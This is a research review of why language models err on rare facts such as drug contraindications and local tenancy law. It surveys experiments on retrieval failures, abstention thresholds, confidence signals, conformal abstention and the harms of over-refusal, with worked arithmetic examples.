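### Where law differs from medicine

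Text about other places can mislead a model about local law. Articles from many countries can reinforce the same drug warning, but a thousand pages on deposits in California contain nothing reliable about deposits in New South Wales. Those pages may even make a wrong answer more likely, if the common rule displaces the local one as Hu and colleagues describe for competing associations. Comparing the wrong Sydney answers with the law of California, England and other Australian states would show how often this happens.

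Statutes often have one authoritative text, and its wording is the rule. Errors about them are therefore easier to identify than errors about drugs, where a label summarises evidence about the body and reputable databases disagree about which combinations are dangerous. Case law is harder to check, because a rule may be spread over several decisions, and a later court can overturn one of them without changing its text. The overturned decision, and everything people wrote about it while it was still good law, can remain in the training text.

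Legal rules can also change quickly. The Department of Labor's lawyers spend almost six months each year updating their comparison of unemployment rules, while the FDA's boxed warning about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis dates from 2011. Californian guides long cited subsection (g)(1) for the 21-day deposit rule, so the model that cited it had probably learned an older version of the statute. An auditor who checks wrong answers only against current law could mistake outdated answers for gaps in knowledge. Checking the wrong answers against earlier versions of the law too would show how many were once correct.

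## Retrieval experiments: when looking the fact up helps and when it fails

Looking a fact up should remove the disadvantage of rarity, because a model that may need dozens of exposures to memorise a drug warning can read it from a single copy. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right paragraph in the prompt, models no longer did worse on rare facts, but outside such a test the assistant has to find the paragraph itself.

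### Where the fact can be lost

Suppose a patient asks whether ciprofloxacin is safe with myasthenia gravis, and the assistant searches a collection of documents before answering. The warning can get lost in five ways:

1. None of the documents contains it.
2. A document contains it, but the search returns other pages.
3. The passage names only a broader category, such as "neuromuscular disorders".
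4. The passage states the warning, but the model misreads it or follows a different passage.
5. No passage mentions the danger, and the model answers anyway.

A simple formula shows how these failures combine. Count the fact as found only if the model receives a passage that answers the question. A gap in the source, a failed search and an overly broad passage then all count as "not found", and

error = P(found) × error when found + P(not found) × P(answers anyway) × error when guessing.

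Take some invented figures. The system finds the fact for 60% of questions and gets 10% of those wrong. When it doesn't find the fact, it answers anyway 30% of the time, and 40% of those guesses are wrong. The error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4, which is 6% + 4.8%, or 10.8% of all questions. Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Invented case | Wrong | No answer | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
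| Starting figures | 10.8% | 28% | 61.2% |
| Search finds 90% instead of 60% | 10.2% | 7% | 82.8% |
| Error when found falls from 10% to 5% | 7.8% | 28% | 64.2% |
| Model always answers | 22% | 0% | 78% |

Much better search hardly changes the error rate here. It mainly turns abstentions into right answers, because this model already abstains on most questions when the search fails. If the model always answered, the same improvement in search would cut errors from 22% to 13%. Better search lowers the error rate only if the model's error rate after a successful search is smaller than its probability of answering after a failed search times its error rate on those answers.

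For obscure facts, a 40% error rate on guesses is probably too optimistic. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six open models 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which people had marked those containing the answers. On the 366 questions where some models found a marked document and others didn't, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and those that didn't, 2.2%. The failures include runs that ended without an answer, so 97.8% is not the rate of wrong guesses, but memory was clearly almost no help.

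### Deciding whether to search

An assistant that can search still has to choose when to do so. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues based that choice on the subject's popularity. Their system, Adaptive Retrieval, fetched a Wikipedia paragraph if the subject's page views fell below a threshold and otherwise let the model answer from memory. They set a separate threshold for each type of question.

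The adaptive systems searched only when a question's subject was less popular, because a poor paragraph could spoil a good answer. When GPT-3 always received one paragraph, 17% of its answers changed from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where it helped but only 14% of those where it hurt. The best adaptive system answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system that always or never searched. Deciding by popularity would fail for the ciprofloxacin warning, though, because the drug is well known and the system would answer from memory.

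Current assistants usually decide for themselves whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a search. When models chose to search, searching generally improved their answers, but those answers were still worse than the ones they gave to prompts where they chose not to search. The paper concludes that models are good at judging when they don't need to search. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the unsearched prompts may have been easier, and the comparison doesn't show whether a search would have improved those answers too.

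In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. Without search, the models abstained more often on the invented items and made things up more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves enough traces in training text to encourage a guess. If those traces also make a model less likely to search, it would skip searches where they are most needed, but they didn't test this.

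### How search engines miss rare facts

The two common ways to search text are keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gives unusual words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", but it can also confuse one obscure name with another.

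Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, measured how often the top 20 retrieved passages contained the answer. On ordinary Google questions, an embedding system trained on such questions succeeded 80.1% of the time and keyword search 64.4%. On simple questions about named people, places and works, the embedding system fell to 49.7% and keyword search rose to 72.0%. On "Where was [name] born?", the embedding system succeeded 25.4% of the time and keyword search 75.3%. The embedding system did well on the most common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer, while keyword search was less sensitive to rarity.

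Unfamiliar names explained only part of the embedding system's errors. Extra training on birthplace questions about other people raised its score on birthplace questions from 25.4% to 73.9%. Retraining only the part that represents passages produced nearly all of this gain, which suggests that the system had been placing passages about different people too close together. Across all 24 question types, however, the score rose only to 56.2%, and on the Google questions it fell to 62.8%.

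Newer embedding systems have overtaken keyword search on several tests. *RARE* (2026) found that their lead shrinks in collections of legal, financial and patent documents, where many documents are alike. In the legal collection, the top ten keyword results contained 49% of the information needed, compared with 65% for general Wikipedia questions. A collection of fifty states' versions of the same tenancy rule would be similarly hard to search.

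Newer retrieval systems still have blind spots. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found in *With Argus Eyes* that some entities rarely appear in search results, even for relevant queries, and that software can predict many of these misses before anyone searches. Adding reference text to the affected documents improved ranking scores by about 3 to 5 points out of 100. Rarity is only one possible cause of a blind spot, so this study is weaker evidence about rare facts than the 2021 experiment.

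The position of a warning within a document also affects retrieval. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that embedding search gets worse when the relevant text comes late in a passage, whereas keyword search doesn't. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that embedding systems also favor short passages, repeated names and exact spellings. When a decoy passage combined these features but lacked the answer, the systems ranked the passage with the answer above it less than 10% of the time. A long drug label that mentions a danger once, near the end, has nearly all the features that lower a passage's ranking. Splitting the label into short sections before indexing it should help.

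The model's choice of search terms can matter as much as the search engine. Liu and Zhu tested six models with the same engine, and the average share of answer-containing documents each model found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%. The weakest model searched the most and repeated itself the most. Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, so continuing to search with poor queries did little to help.

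A few extra searches can still help. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test on recent news, raising the limit from one search to seven improved every model's accuracy by 4 to 64.5 points. For ciprofloxacin, a useful second query would name its drug family, the fluoroquinolones, because a document about the family may contain the warning without naming the drug.

### When the passage does not answer the question

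A passage can be about the right drug and still not contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient if someone could draw a plausible answer to the question from it. The answer need not be true, so a page that falsely calls a drug harmless would count as sufficient. If the question is about myasthenia gravis, a warning about "neuromuscular disorders" would count only if the passage also made clear that myasthenia gravis is one of them.

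They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort passages, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. The larger models they tested answered well when the passages were sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when they weren't. Adding passages reduced abstention in all three of those models:

| Model | Abstained without passages | Abstained with passages |
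|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this decline is welcome, because the passages supplied answers the models lacked. But Joren and colleagues suspect that any supplied text, even text that doesn't answer the question, makes a model more confident. These models are two years old, and some newer ones abstain far more readily when answering from memory.

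Blocking every answer based on an insufficient passage would also discard many correct ones, because the models still got 35–62% of those questions right. Some were yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model could fill the gap from memory. A better filter, which combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, raised accuracy on the questions the model did answer by 2–10 percentage points in the best cases.

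A search system may also return nothing even when the information exists. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026) tested three systems on African companies that few web pages describe. When the simplest system, a keyword search, gave no value, the information was unavailable 73% of the time. For a more complex AI agent, the figure was 52%. The agent had no way to check a single named company, so on 45 of 66 such requests it stopped without starting any research. On 20 of the other 21, it reported different companies. When asked about 24 companies that the researchers had made up, it returned real companies for 5, while the simpler systems never stated a value for any of them. A drug checker with the same fault might describe levofloxacin when asked about ciprofloxacin, or report nothing because it never ran a search.

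### Repeated, outdated and conflicting pages

Web search can still fail on rare facts, because more common claims can crowd them out of the results. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of Wikipedia passages and left the true source in place. One copy overturned 29–48% of the answers that models had got right, and eight copies overturned 58–73%. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and could make at most four searches, so leading assistants may be misled less often.

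The copies of the false claim misled the models mainly by keeping them from finding the true source. Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model retrieved that source in 53–72% of cases when there was one copy, but in 20–31% when there were eight, because the copies filled the top results and the models stopped searching. The models adopted the false claim 25–34% of the time when they retrieved the true source, compared with 70–85% when they didn't. Models could miss a drug warning in the same way, even without any false pages, if enough articles about treating infections fill the top results.

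Training can make models more likely to answer when the evidence is missing. When Yang and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to 3–14%. They then trained models with a penalty for wrong answers and a bonus for reaching the source. When there were eight copies of a false claim, these models adopted it in 29–31% of cases. The models still reached the true source on only about a quarter of all questions.

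Outdated pages can also lead a model to answer wrongly, even when the search results include the correct page. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on questions whose answers change. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To explain the remaining errors, they gave each model only the correct pages, then added back the other search results. In the most common type of error, the model answered correctly from the correct pages alone but wrongly when it also saw conflicting ones.

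That seems to contradict Liu and Zhu, who report that five of their six models failed mostly because they never found the evidence. Differences between the questions probably explain much of the discrepancy. Liu and Zhu's questions required a long search for obscure documents, while the questions about changing facts had many pages with conflicting answers. A question about an obscure drug interaction is more like Liu and Zhu's, and one about a tenancy rule that changed last year is more like those about changing facts.

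Choosing the newest page is not a reliable way to find the correct answer. Hu, Singh and colleagues found that it would have worked in two existing tests, because nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one. On the real web, a new page may answer a slightly different question, or an unreliable site may republish an old claim under a new date. For example, a 2026 guide to Californian rental deposits is newer than a 2024 New South Wales statute but does not help a tenant in Sydney.

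When a retrieved passage conflicts with a model's memory, the passage should usually prevail if the fact is obscure, because the model's memory of it is weak. The passage should also prevail if it comes from the current statute and the model has confidently recalled an old rule. But most of the paragraphs that spoiled GPT-3's answers didn't contain the right answer, and in those cases the model should have kept its answer from memory. The choice should therefore depend on whether the passage addresses the question, who published it, and how confident the model is in its own answer.

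### Drug records and exact lookup

Official drug records avoid many of these problems, but only if the system finds the right record. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini access to South Korea's database of contraindications. They tested it on 100 questions each about pregnancy, children and pairs of drugs, and half of each set concerned a real contraindication.

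| Type of question | GPT-4o mini alone | With the drug records |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% |
| Children | 50% | 92% |
| Pairs of drugs | 51% | 79% |

Adding the records improved accuracy but shifted the errors from false alarms to missed dangers. Judging from the scores that Bang and colleagues report, GPT-4o mini alone called nearly every pair of drugs contraindicated, so it missed almost no dangers but raised a false alarm on almost every safe pair. With the records, it raised at most two false alarms but labeled 21 of the 50 dangerous pairs as not contraindicated. If a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, the version with the records could be more harmful despite its higher accuracy of 79%.

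All 50 dangerous pairs came from the database, so missing records can't explain the 21 misses. The system converted the records into text and searched them by keywords and embeddings, but it didn't find the right record for those 21 pairs. It then treated "no record found" as "not contraindicated". In terms of the formula, it found the records for 58% of the dangerous pairs, answered anyway on all the rest, and got every one of those answers wrong.

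An exact lookup would instead convert each brand name into its active ingredient, then search the database for the record that lists both ingredients. If the names were converted correctly, it should find all 50, but Bang and colleagues didn't test this. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) provide some support in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*. On general-knowledge questions, fetching documents by the names in the question produced more accurate answers than searching for similar text.

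Exact lookup fails if the software misidentifies a drug or if the database files the danger under a narrower name, such as *adult-onset* myasthenia gravis. It can also miss a danger by searching the wrong field, since drug labels state most dangers outside the "Contraindications" section. An empty result is reassuring only if the database is complete for that kind of danger and the software has recognised both names. Free-text search remains useful for questions that no database field covers, such as what to do after a patient has already taken both drugs.

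### Web search in medicine and law

Fan and colleagues tested search on questions about medical guidelines and legal problems. They required models to cite a source for each claim, then used software to check each source. The rates below are the shares of claims whose source didn't exist or didn't support them, so a true claim with a bad citation counts as a failure.

| Model | Medical, no search | Medical, search | Legal, no search | Legal, search |
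|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 74.0% | 48.8% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 29.2% | 44.8% | 33.0% |

Search helped both models greatly in medicine but only one of them in law. Some of the legal questions were bar-exam problems about general principles, which a model may already know, so search may have added less.

Finding a real source was also easier than reporting it accurately. On another set of questions, about research papers, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited sources still did not support 51.6% of the model's claims. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the search results. Many drug labels and court rules are PDFs, so an assistant that cannot open them may cite the right document after seeing only a snippet of it.

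Specialised legal tools search professional databases instead of the open web. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found the error rates of 17% to 33% that UNC Law Library cites. The products date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the causes are still relevant. Some searches returned the wrong document, and some answers relied on a real authority that did not apply, for instance because it came from another jurisdiction or had been overruled. A larger database would not correct either mistake.

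### What better search can fix

Better search can recover a fact that the source contains. For five of Liu and Zhu's six models, failures to find the evidence made up 52–64% of all errors, and on the open web the figure was 68–88% for the four models tested. Varied queries, a combination of keyword and embedding search, and exact lookup for named drugs address these search failures, but they do little to stop a model from misreading the documents it finds. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the right documents, it still got about 12.5% of the questions wrong.

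Fixing other failures requires a better source. Searching Wikipedia won't find a danger that only the drug's label mentions, such as the link between ketoconazole and torsades de pointes. An index of old tenancy guides won't contain this year's rule, and a search can't find a county court's deadline until someone adds the court's own rules to the index. A better source doesn't help if nobody has studied the two drugs together.

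A hospital or law firm could diagnose its own system by sampling wrong answers and checking by hand whether the source contains the fact each one needed. If the fact is missing, the source is at fault. Otherwise, staff can ask the question again with only the relevant passage in the prompt. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble reading the passage. If the answer is now right, staff can add back the original search results and ask once more. A wrong answer at this point suggests that the other pages distracted the model, while a right one suggests that the search had missed the passage.

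## Abstention experiments: declining to answer when the fact is not known

When a model hasn't learned a fact and a search doesn't find it, abstaining is usually safest. A good abstention policy needs an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct and a threshold below which the model abstains. Setting the threshold takes only arithmetic, but estimating the probability is hard, especially for rare facts.

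### Telling a model what an error costs

If an error loses L points and a correct answer earns 1, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. OpenAI's 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.

Most tests don't give the model the value of L, the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which include the scoring rule in the question. For example, the rule might be that an error loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. The rule can also give partial credit, with 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so both versions reward the same behaviour.

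Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, no single score can fairly rank a model that guesses readily against one that often abstains, because each may suit a different use. With a stated penalty, a tester can check whether the same model guesses freely when the penalty is zero and abstains more as it rises. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. It avoids a weakness of asking models for a confidence percentage. A model that gave only false answers, each labelled 0% confident, would be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but could still mislead people who ignore the label.

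Stating the penalty for a wrong answer made the four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment more cautious, though still not cautious enough at penalties of 3 and 9. Patients who ask about two drugs don't state a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A developer would therefore have to put the penalty in the assistant's standing instructions or train the model to recognise when the stakes are high.

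### Probabilities and stated confidence

The probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer is one signal of whether the answer is right. In the study by Zhang and colleagues that also counted phrases in training text, this probability predicted errors better than any other single signal. But a familiar wrong answer can also have a high probability.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) asked six older models who directed certain films, who performed certain songs and where certain basketball players were born. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers, measured by the probabilities they assigned to those answers, was 0.765. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named a person or place better known than the correct one. When ChatGPT answered wrongly about films and songs, its confidence tended to be higher if Wikipedia articles often mentioned the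 wrong name alongside the subject of the question (correlations of 0.50 and 0.66). There was almost no such correlation for basketball players, whose names rarely appear alongside any city.

When Ni and colleagues added popularity data to the confidence estimate, average confidence in wrong answers fell to 0.254. A broader measure of how well confidence matched correctness improved much less, from 77% to 84%, so part of the fall may reflect lower confidence overall. The correction also relies on counts of name pairs, which are a poor measure for drug warnings.

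Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *One Score, Two Decisions*, by Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), tests this on rare diseases. The researchers gave models lists of symptoms and other findings from 2,000 patient records and asked for up to five possible diagnoses, each with a stated confidence. They classed diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000 as ultra-rare and more common ones as less rare.

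They scored each confidence signal by AUROC, the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On ultra-rare diseases, stated confidence scored 0.51 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.78 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.91 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger models' stated confidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

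The percentages themselves were much less useful. The 32-billion-parameter model was overconfident about both groups, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If it had answered only when its confidence was above 90%, it would still have given many wrong diagnoses. The probabilities it assigned to its words were even less useful. Their AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.36, so on ultra-rare diseases the model tended to give its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones.

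These results concern diseases that few patients have, which may not be the diseases that few people write about. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate rarity among patients from rarity in text by comparing diseases with similar numbers of records in their collection. The difference in accuracy between the groups hardly shrank, but the number of records is only a rough measure of how often a disease appeared in training, and they didn't repeat the comparison for the confidence signals.

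*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) offers more evidence that familiarity can mislead. In its multiple-choice test, models' accuracy fell from 45% when they chose the least popular options to 3% when they chose the most popular, while their average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59. Because 3% is far below chance, popular options must seldom have been correct in this test, and accuracy would probably fall less on ordinary questions. Even so, the models' confidence was almost no help in identifying which answers to withhold.

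### Agreement among repeated answers

A system can also ask the model the same question several times and abstain if the answers disagree. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, then calculates −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. If a model gives a court's filing deadline as 21 days in six replies, 28 days in three and 14 days in one, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten replies give 21 days, the entropy is zero, even if 21 days is wrong.

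Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small Llama model's false answers were identical in all ten replies. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such errors "self-consistent" and defines them as wrong answers that keep the same meaning in all 15 further samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy misses these errors because it measures how likely an answer is compared with the model's other answers, not how likely the answer is to be true.

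None of these three studies reports whether agreement works better for common facts than for rare ones. In the three-city legal audit, answers that the models repeated more often contained fewer errors, but the audit couldn't measure how rare each law was in training text.

The form of the question probably matters more than rarity alone. A model guessing an unknown telephone number will rarely produce the same one twice. But suppose a model has learned nothing about a particular pair of drugs and says "no interaction" 95% of the time, because most pairs don't interact. Ten independent replies would all be "no interaction" about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The agreement would come from the general pattern, but a system that relies on agreement between replies would mistake it for knowledge of the pair.

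### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes and estimates whether each claim is reliable. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that marks individual claims, so it can flag the year in a sentence without flagging the person's profession. For biographies written by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's AUROC was 0.953 for the most popular people and 0.937 for the least popular. This small decline is the best direct evidence that a confidence signal can work nearly as well on obscure subjects as on popular ones.

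The test was easier than it may appear, though. The least popular group included anyone whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views a month, and people near that limit are hardly obscure. More importantly, the researchers trained and scored the probe on how often claims lacked support across repeated samples. If the model makes the same false claim every time, the probe may learn to treat it as certain. The scores therefore show that the probe can predict disagreement with little computation, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can find errors that an agreement check would miss.

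In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined which errors leave an internal trace. They asked Llama 3 and Mistral models 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the internal connections that carry information from the subject's name to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as associated with the subject if blocking these connections greatly changed its probabilities. One such error is "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", because Obama has strong links to the city. If blocking made little difference, the answer was closer to a blind guess.

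Existing detectors separated the Llama model's blind guesses from its right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. The model seems to produce associated errors in much the same way as it recalls true facts, so a detector that recognises recall will often classify them as correct.

The mix of errors changed sharply with the subject's popularity, again measured by Wikipedia page views:

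| Llama 3 answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, associated with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, close to a blind guess | 94% | 34% |

Only about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects were hard to detect, compared with 29% on the most popular. Internal signals may therefore work better on obscure subjects than on famous ones. But if a model wrongly recommends ciprofloxacin because the drug is strongly associated with infections, the probe could classify the error as genuine recall.

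An error detector that already uses a model's output may also gain little from the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the signals available from the output into one strong detector. Adding internal activity raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. This is mildly encouraging for hospitals that use a commercial model, because they usually can't see its internal activity.

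### Too few right answers to select

Even a perfect signal can't help much if the model is almost always wrong. Jiang and colleagues use a simple limit to make this point. If a model's first answer is right in a share p of all cases, and the system answers a share c of them, then

accuracy of the answers given ≤ p / c,

or 100% if p/c is larger than 1. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right on 4.3% of ultra-rare cases, or 43 in every 1,000. If the system answers for 100 of those patients, at most 43 of its answers can be right. To reach 90% accuracy, it would have to abstain for at least 95% of patients, even if it could identify every right answer.

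The smaller models also had trouble using their own confidence to choose which cases to answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest confidence to 92% of ultra-rare cases, and only 5% of those answers were right. DeepSeek V4 Pro did far better, getting 18.6% of ultra-rare cases right overall and about 76% of the tenth in which it was most confident. The 76% figure breaks ties between equally confident answers in the model's favour, yet it is only just above the threshold for a penalty of 3 and well below the 90% needed for a penalty of 9.

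### Conformal abstention and what an average can hide

Conformal abstention is a way to choose the cut-off for any of these signals from data. In Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues' *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), the signal is the number of repeated answers that match. The developer collects n questions with known answers, called a calibration set, and finds the lowest cut-off at which

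(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 99 questions and α at 5%, the cut-off may let through at most four wrong answers. The expected error rate on a new question is then no higher than 5%. This holds however poor the signal is, because a poor signal simply forces the system to abstain more often.

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the calibration set. It also limits errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong meets the 5% limit, although a quarter of its answers are false.

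An average can also hide failures on rare facts. Suppose that a system answers everything and is right on 97.5% of common questions, which make up 90% of the total, and on 72.5% of the rare remainder. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 97.5% + 0.1 × 72.5% = 95%.

The system meets the 5% limit, yet its error rate on rare questions is 27.5%, eleven times the rate on common ones.

A developer could set a separate cut-off for rare questions, but would need a way to recognise them and enough of them to calibrate the cut-off. For a 1% limit, the formula requires at least 99 rare questions, even if the system gets none wrong. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a particular cut-off can exceed the limit. Proving that one finished system meets the limit takes more questions.

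### How many trials it takes to prove a low error rate

A developer who wants 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1% needs about 300 independent answers with no errors. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of no errors in n answers would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 473 answers. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a system that declines nine questions in ten needs about 3,000 questions to produce 300 answers.

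Many kinds of rare fact have too few instances for that many trials. Asking about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis in 300 different ways tests how the system handles wording, but it tests only one fact. A question about tenancy deposits has at most fifty state-level answers in the United States. If a system got all fifty right and we treated them as a random sample, we could rule out only error rates above about 5.8%.

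A developer can avoid this problem when the list is short and complete, as with the fifty state rules, by testing every item. The main remaining uncertainty is whether the system will answer correctly when people reword the question or ask it again. Unusual combinations of drugs and illnesses can't all be tested, because there are too many to list, and the next patient may have one that nobody has tested.

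Related questions make the shortage of test cases worse. Jiang and colleagues calculated how many cases they would need to certify their program, which matches patients' findings to disease profiles. If it answered for a tenth of ultra-rare cases, showing that it was at least 80% accurate on them would take about 2,660 answered cases, or 26,600 patients. The number is high partly because the program's accuracy on those cases was about 81%, barely above the target. A 70% target would need only about 50 answered cases.

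The program tends to get the same result, right or wrong, for patients with the same disease, so the roughly 940 ultra-rare cases contained only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones. When the program was calibrated on some diseases and tested on others, its error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of the trials. A hospital would face the same difficulty, since some of its patients will have diseases that were not in the calibration set.

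### Testing and training models to abstain

Questions about things that don't exist are easy to produce in large numbers, and the right response is always to say that the thing doesn't exist or to abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses made-up concepts for this reason and reports that models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones. If this holds, made-up concepts would ease the shortage of test questions. However, Fan and colleagues found that models without search abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. Tests that use imaginary drugs may therefore overestimate how cautious a model is about real ones.

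A test that uses invented concepts also needs similarly obscure real facts. Without them, the tester can't see how many right answers the model withholds.

In the multiple-choice test of popular options, models picked "none of the above" only 11% of the time when it was correct, and picked the most popular name 34% of the time. By contrast, two of the models in the audit of drug warnings abstained on more than half of the contraindication questions. The tendency to abstain evidently depends on the model and the test, so a model that does well on one benchmark may not be cautious elsewhere.

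Training can make models abstain more, but it works best on errors that are already easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions that it had got wrong, while keeping its right answers. It learned to refuse 82% of such questions when they trained it on blind guesses, but only 33% when they trained it on associated errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains models to vary their answers more, so that the answers are more likely to disagree when the model is guessing.

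A developer could also use the scoring rule as the reward in training. This can make a model act on a good confidence signal, but it can't make up for the lack of one. Suppose a model is right on 40% of obscure questions but can't tell which ones. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, answering gives an average score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 9, or −5 points per question, so the reward would teach the model to abstain on all of them. For every hundred questions, it would avoid 60 wrong answers but also withhold 40 right ones.

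### The harm that refusals do

Some of the withheld answers will be correct warnings. If a model has low confidence in the correct answer that ciprofloxacin is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis, a strict threshold may suppress the warning, and the patient may take the drug. A person who can't reach a pharmacist may turn to a less careful chatbot or an internet forum. Refusing then does harm if those sources are wrong more often than the withheld answers would have been.

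Jiang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system. The clinicians seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A drug checker that shows a blank when its confidence is low could have the same effect, so it should display a message that it has not checked the combination.

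A system can also abstain more often for some patients than for others. Jiang and colleagues' program marked its most confident diagnoses for doctors to consider first. It marked none for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings, but marked diagnoses for 24.6% of those with more than fifteen. Its first diagnosis was right for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. Patients at a first appointment, or in clinics that keep brief records, would rarely benefit from the mark. Leaving diagnoses unmarked is less harmful than hiding them, because doctors would still see the program's full list.

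A single penalty for wrong answers is part of the problem, because it treats every wrong answer to a question alike. Suppose a needless warning to check with a pharmacist does as much harm as a correct warning does good, while false reassurance does 99 times as much harm as correct reassurance does good. Giving the warning then requires at least a 50% probability that the interaction is dangerous, and saying that the two drugs are safe together requires at least a 99% probability that they are. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a dangerous interaction should give the warning. If it assigns 5%, neither answer is justified, and it should say that it found no reliable information and that this does not mean the combination is safe.

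## Deployment policies and how to compare their harm

A hospital, law firm or software company that runs an assistant has to decide in advance what the assistant should do when it may not know a fact.

### The options and the evidence for each

The simplest policy is to let the model answer everything. Most closed-book tests of leading models come close to measuring this policy, so its error rate is fairly well known for obscure trivia but not for rare warnings.

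An operator can instead send safety questions to an authoritative record, such as a drug database or the current statutes. The evidence for this policy comes from simulations. When Rayeed and colleagues used drug labels instead of ordinary reference text for questions about dangers, accuracy rose if the label listed the condition and fell slightly if it didn't. The Korean system also became more accurate with official drug records, but it treated a failed search as proof of safety. Researchers wrote the questions in both tests, so neither shows how well the policy works when patients ask in their own words.

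Under a stricter policy, the assistant answers only when it can quote a source. Rayeed and colleagues propose a version for drug questions. If a passage names the patient's exact condition, the assistant answers and cites the sentence. If it names only a broader family of diseases, the assistant checks a medical classification to see which conditions belong to that family. If it names neither, the assistant abstains and says which source it checked. So far they have tested only the step that sends each question to the right kind of source.

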